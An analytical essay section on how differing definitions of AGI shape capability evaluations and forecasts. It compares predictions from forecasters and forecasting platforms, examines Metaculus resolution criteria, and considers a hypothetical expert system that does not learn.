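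Researchers who all state their definitions can still reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applied six approaches to the claim that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGIs because they outperformed a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based directly on task performance supported the claim. DeepMind's levels, the psychological tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet's learning efficiency did not. An economic definition required evidence about replaced workers, and the sixth approach does not give a yes-or-no answer. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so other people might sort them differently.

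### Reporting several properties instead

If the definitions measure different things, evaluators could report each of those things and leave out the verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues already publish ten scores with their total. A profile that served Xu, Morris and Chollet alike would need a few more entries:

| Property | What an evaluator could report |
|---|---|
| Range | Which kinds of tasks the system can do |
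| Performance | How well it does them, compared with skilled people |
| Learning | How much it improves with practice, and how much remains a month later |
| Developer intervention | What developers changed for each new kind of task |
| Resources | The computing, time and money it used |

People who disagree about the term "artificial general intelligence" could accept the same profile of a system. The imagined System A, an expert that learns nothing lasting, and System B, a fast learner with few skills, would have nearly opposite profiles.

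Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would also stop asking whether a model is intelligent, and measure how broadly and reliably it performs. They point out that an average can hide important differences. Two models may both succeed at half of all tasks, although one fails the hardest half and the other fails at random, including at easy tasks. They therefore look at *ψ*(*h*), the average success at tasks of difficulty *h*, and calculate how widely the successes are spread around their average difficulty *h̄*:

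*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² *ψ*(*h*) d*h*, and generality Γ = 1/*S*

Used alone, this measure can give a more capable model a lower score. A model that does every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond it has a generality of about 3.5. A model that does every task up to difficulty 4 can do all of those tasks and many more, but its generality is only about 0.4 because its successes cover a wider range of difficulty. The measure is informative only alongside a measure of how difficult the tasks were, which is a good argument for a profile. Dhar and colleagues also leave out learning, so a large collection of fixed programs could do well on their measure.

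Someone still has to select the tasks for a profile, and "range" means little without the list that Majumdar asks for. A long profile also lets a company advertise its best number and keep quiet about the rest. Laws and contracts often need a yes-or-no answer, but a single property can provide one. For example, a regulator could require extra tests for any system that keeps learning after sale, without deciding whether it is an AGI.

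Who fills in the profile also matters. Aguilera Briones wants anyone who adopts a definition of AGI to record who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it, and who may change it later. To check the entry on developer intervention, outsiders would usually need the developers' own records.

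## How much do forecasts of AGI depend on the definition?

A company can publish a profile of a system without deciding whether it is an AGI, but nobody can check a prediction of when AGI will arrive without knowing what would count as AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score this. The report grades the previous year's ten predictions, with two marked correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Predictions with several conditions are scored on all of them, but "AGI 2027" has none.

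### What forecasters are predicting

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines its events more carefully. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's November 10 forecasts for two of them. The easier event is a "superhuman AI researcher", which arrives when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. All the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The harder event is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, and they give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

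Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on evidence from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

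Shane Legg's forecasts are for "minimal AGI", a less demanding standard. In an earlier interview, he gave even odds of reaching it by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. On November 25, 2026, he put the chance before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally estimating it at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Demis Hassabis, whose definition of AGI requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, said in October that he expected AGI in two to three years. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, takes this to mean roughly 2028 or 2029.

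Anthropic avoided the term AGI in an official March 2025 forecast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company as expecting "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

Two other forecasts combine the views of many people. LEAP is a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records). Lee reports that its April and May 2026 survey defined AGI as AI that surpasses the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a person costs. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a question with about 1,900 participants on a public forecasting website.

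| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company prefers AI researchers to the best human ones | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | AI does the cognitive tasks people can typically do | About 65% before 2028 |
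| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, after November 10, 2026 | One system can pass four tests | April 15, 2030 |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | AI surpasses the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, within a cost limit | Median of 2050 |
| Benaich, October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |

### The rules on Metaculus

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question on another forecasting site, lists four things a system must be able to do:

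- pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who ask difficult questions and try to unmask it
- assemble a complicated model car from instructions, using suitable robot hands
- average at least 90% on a test of knowledge in many subjects
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

The copy also requires at least 75% in every subject of the knowledge test. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, which preserves Metaculus's own page from February 2026, lists only a required average. If only the average counted, a system could score zero in one of the test's 57 subjects and still pass with 92% in the rest.

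A single "unified" system must meet all four conditions. For example, it must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on a question or describe its progress while it builds the car. The rules exclude a product "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks" like these.

Suppose a company combined a chatbot, a quiz program, a programming model and a robot trained only to build model cars, and added a switch to send each test to the right one. This bundle would fail, because no part of it could both build the car and talk about it. If the company then let the chatbot watch through the robot's camera and read a record of its movements, the chatbot could describe the work, although the robot would still be useless for any other job. The rules seem to exclude this product too, since they require "a single system applicable to many problems", but someone would have to judge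 how specialised its parts were.

A committee of the question's author and two AI experts could make that decision. The question can also resolve through a direct demonstration or a credible statement by developers that their system meets all the conditions. Greg Brockman's remark that "we're there" would not be enough, because he didn't mention the tests.

The rules require very little learning after deployment. A judge in the Turing test could teach the system an invented card game, so it might have to learn within the conversation, but nobody would check whether it remembered the game the next day. Developers may also prepare the system for these particular tests. The rules require "general robotic capabilities", but one successful assembly counts as proof.

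The creator of a small Manifold prediction market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, worries that a "rigid model" unable to develop truly new capabilities might meet Metaculus's criteria. Traders gave a 76% chance that the criteria would prove too weak, though the creator will resolve the market mainly by judging whether the system that meets them deserves to be called AGI.

Metaculus's rules require a system to be able to control a robot, which makes them stricter in this respect than most definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues' levels don't require physical skills, and LEAP's definition excludes physical work. A system that could do any office job but couldn't control a robot wouldn't count as AGI on Metaculus, so the 2030 date is partly a forecast about robotics.

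### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

*The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026) argues that most debates about when AGI will arrive are about definitions rather than technology. Comparing the same people's forecasts of two different events gives some idea of how much the definition matters.

Legg expects full AGI, which includes achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. Forecasts by Metaculus users show a similar gap. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked them about an easier standard, weakly general AI. In October 2025, they expected a weakly general system in October 2027 and a general one in June 2033, a gap of more than five and a half years. In 2026, they expected them in September 2027 and November 2030, a gap of just over three years. The forecast for general AI was also very uncertain,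 with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036.

A change of definition can therefore move a forecast by several years, but it can't explain why LEAP's median is 2050. Lifland and colleagues forecast AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. Such AI would almost certainly surpass the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, which is LEAP's event, so LEAP's event should come no later unless the AI was too expensive. Yet Lifland and colleagues give their harder event up to a 65% chance before 2028, while LEAP's panel expects the easier one more than twenty years later. Even if both groups adopted the same definition, they would still disagree about how fast AI will improve.

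LEAP's survey ended six months before the November update, so it does not reflect METR's estimate. But the AI Futures Project already expected much faster progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives mid-2028 as Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the "automated coder" milestone, when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

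People who expected fast progress have recently been more accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to doubt a forecast of 2050, though a person can predict the next year and a half well and still be wrong about when AI will do nearly all expert work.

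Forecasts of the same event also change a lot over time. The Metaculus date for general AI moved from June 2033 to April 2030 in little more than a year. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), Hassabis thought in April that AGI was very likely within five years, then said three to five years in June and two to three in October. Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures.

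### Every task or every occupation?

In surveys of AI researchers, changing the wording of the question has shifted forecasts by decades. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For machines being able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the forecasts didn't reach 50% until 2116.

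This 69-year difference is strange because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the date forecast for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The researchers may have pictured different things, since "every task" is abstract, whereas a list of occupations brings to mind surgeons and plumbers, whose work seems hard to automate.

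*The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* uses a shift like this as evidence that debates about dates are really about definitions. The shift is better evidence that many researchers had no settled forecast. A careful definition wouldn't necessarily give them one, because the two questions were already fairly precise.

LEAP's newer question specifies a share of tasks, a level of skill and a maximum cost, so two forecasters are less likely to imagine different events. Its median of 2050 is close to the earlier 2047, but the panel and the event were different, so the similarity doesn't show that opinion stayed the same for three years.

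### Forecasts that depend on learning

Few forecasters predict lasting learning directly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), where he called the lack of continual learning a major obstacle. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. His date for AI that could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish was 2028. He thus expected AI to do a long, specific expert job about four years before it could learn on the job in general.

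François Chollet's forecast also depends on learning, since he defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, he said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and moved his AGI forecast earlier. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't require learning that lasts from one game to the next, so Astra's success is weak evidence about when Patel's event will happen.

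### A forgetful expert in 2027

Suppose a system like the imagined System A, which has expert skills but learns nothing lasting while in use, is released in June 2027. It beats top experts at any task they can finish in a day, costs less than they do and can control a robot.

The table shows only which predicted events would have happened, because a single outcome can't show whether a probability estimate such as 65% was right.

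| Forecast | Has the event happened? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Possibly | A company might prefer thousands of fast, forgetful experts who read each other's reports |
| AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Doubtful | Many jobs depend on months of experience |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Doubtful | Learning a job may count as a typical cognitive task |
| Hassabis's AGI | Probably not | The full range of abilities presumably includes lasting learning |
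| Metaculus's general AI | Yes, if judges consider it unified | None of the tests requires lasting learning |
| LEAP's AGI | Yes, if lasting learning is essential to no more than 10% of tasks | The definition allows failure at the rest |
| Patel's learning on the job | No | The system doesn't improve with experience |
| Benaich's "AGI 2027" | Nobody can say | There is no definition |

The Metaculus question could therefore resolve almost three years before its current estimate, and LEAP's event could occur 23 years before its median forecast, while Patel's forecast was still unresolved.

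None of these forecasts depends on how often developers would have to intervene. The Metaculus question would resolve the same way even if developers retrained the system every week for each new kind of task. A forecaster could ask directly when a system will work for a year in a job whose rules keep changing and finish the year as good at the job as a person who started on the same day. The question would require that developers make no changes to the system's code, weights or harness during that year.
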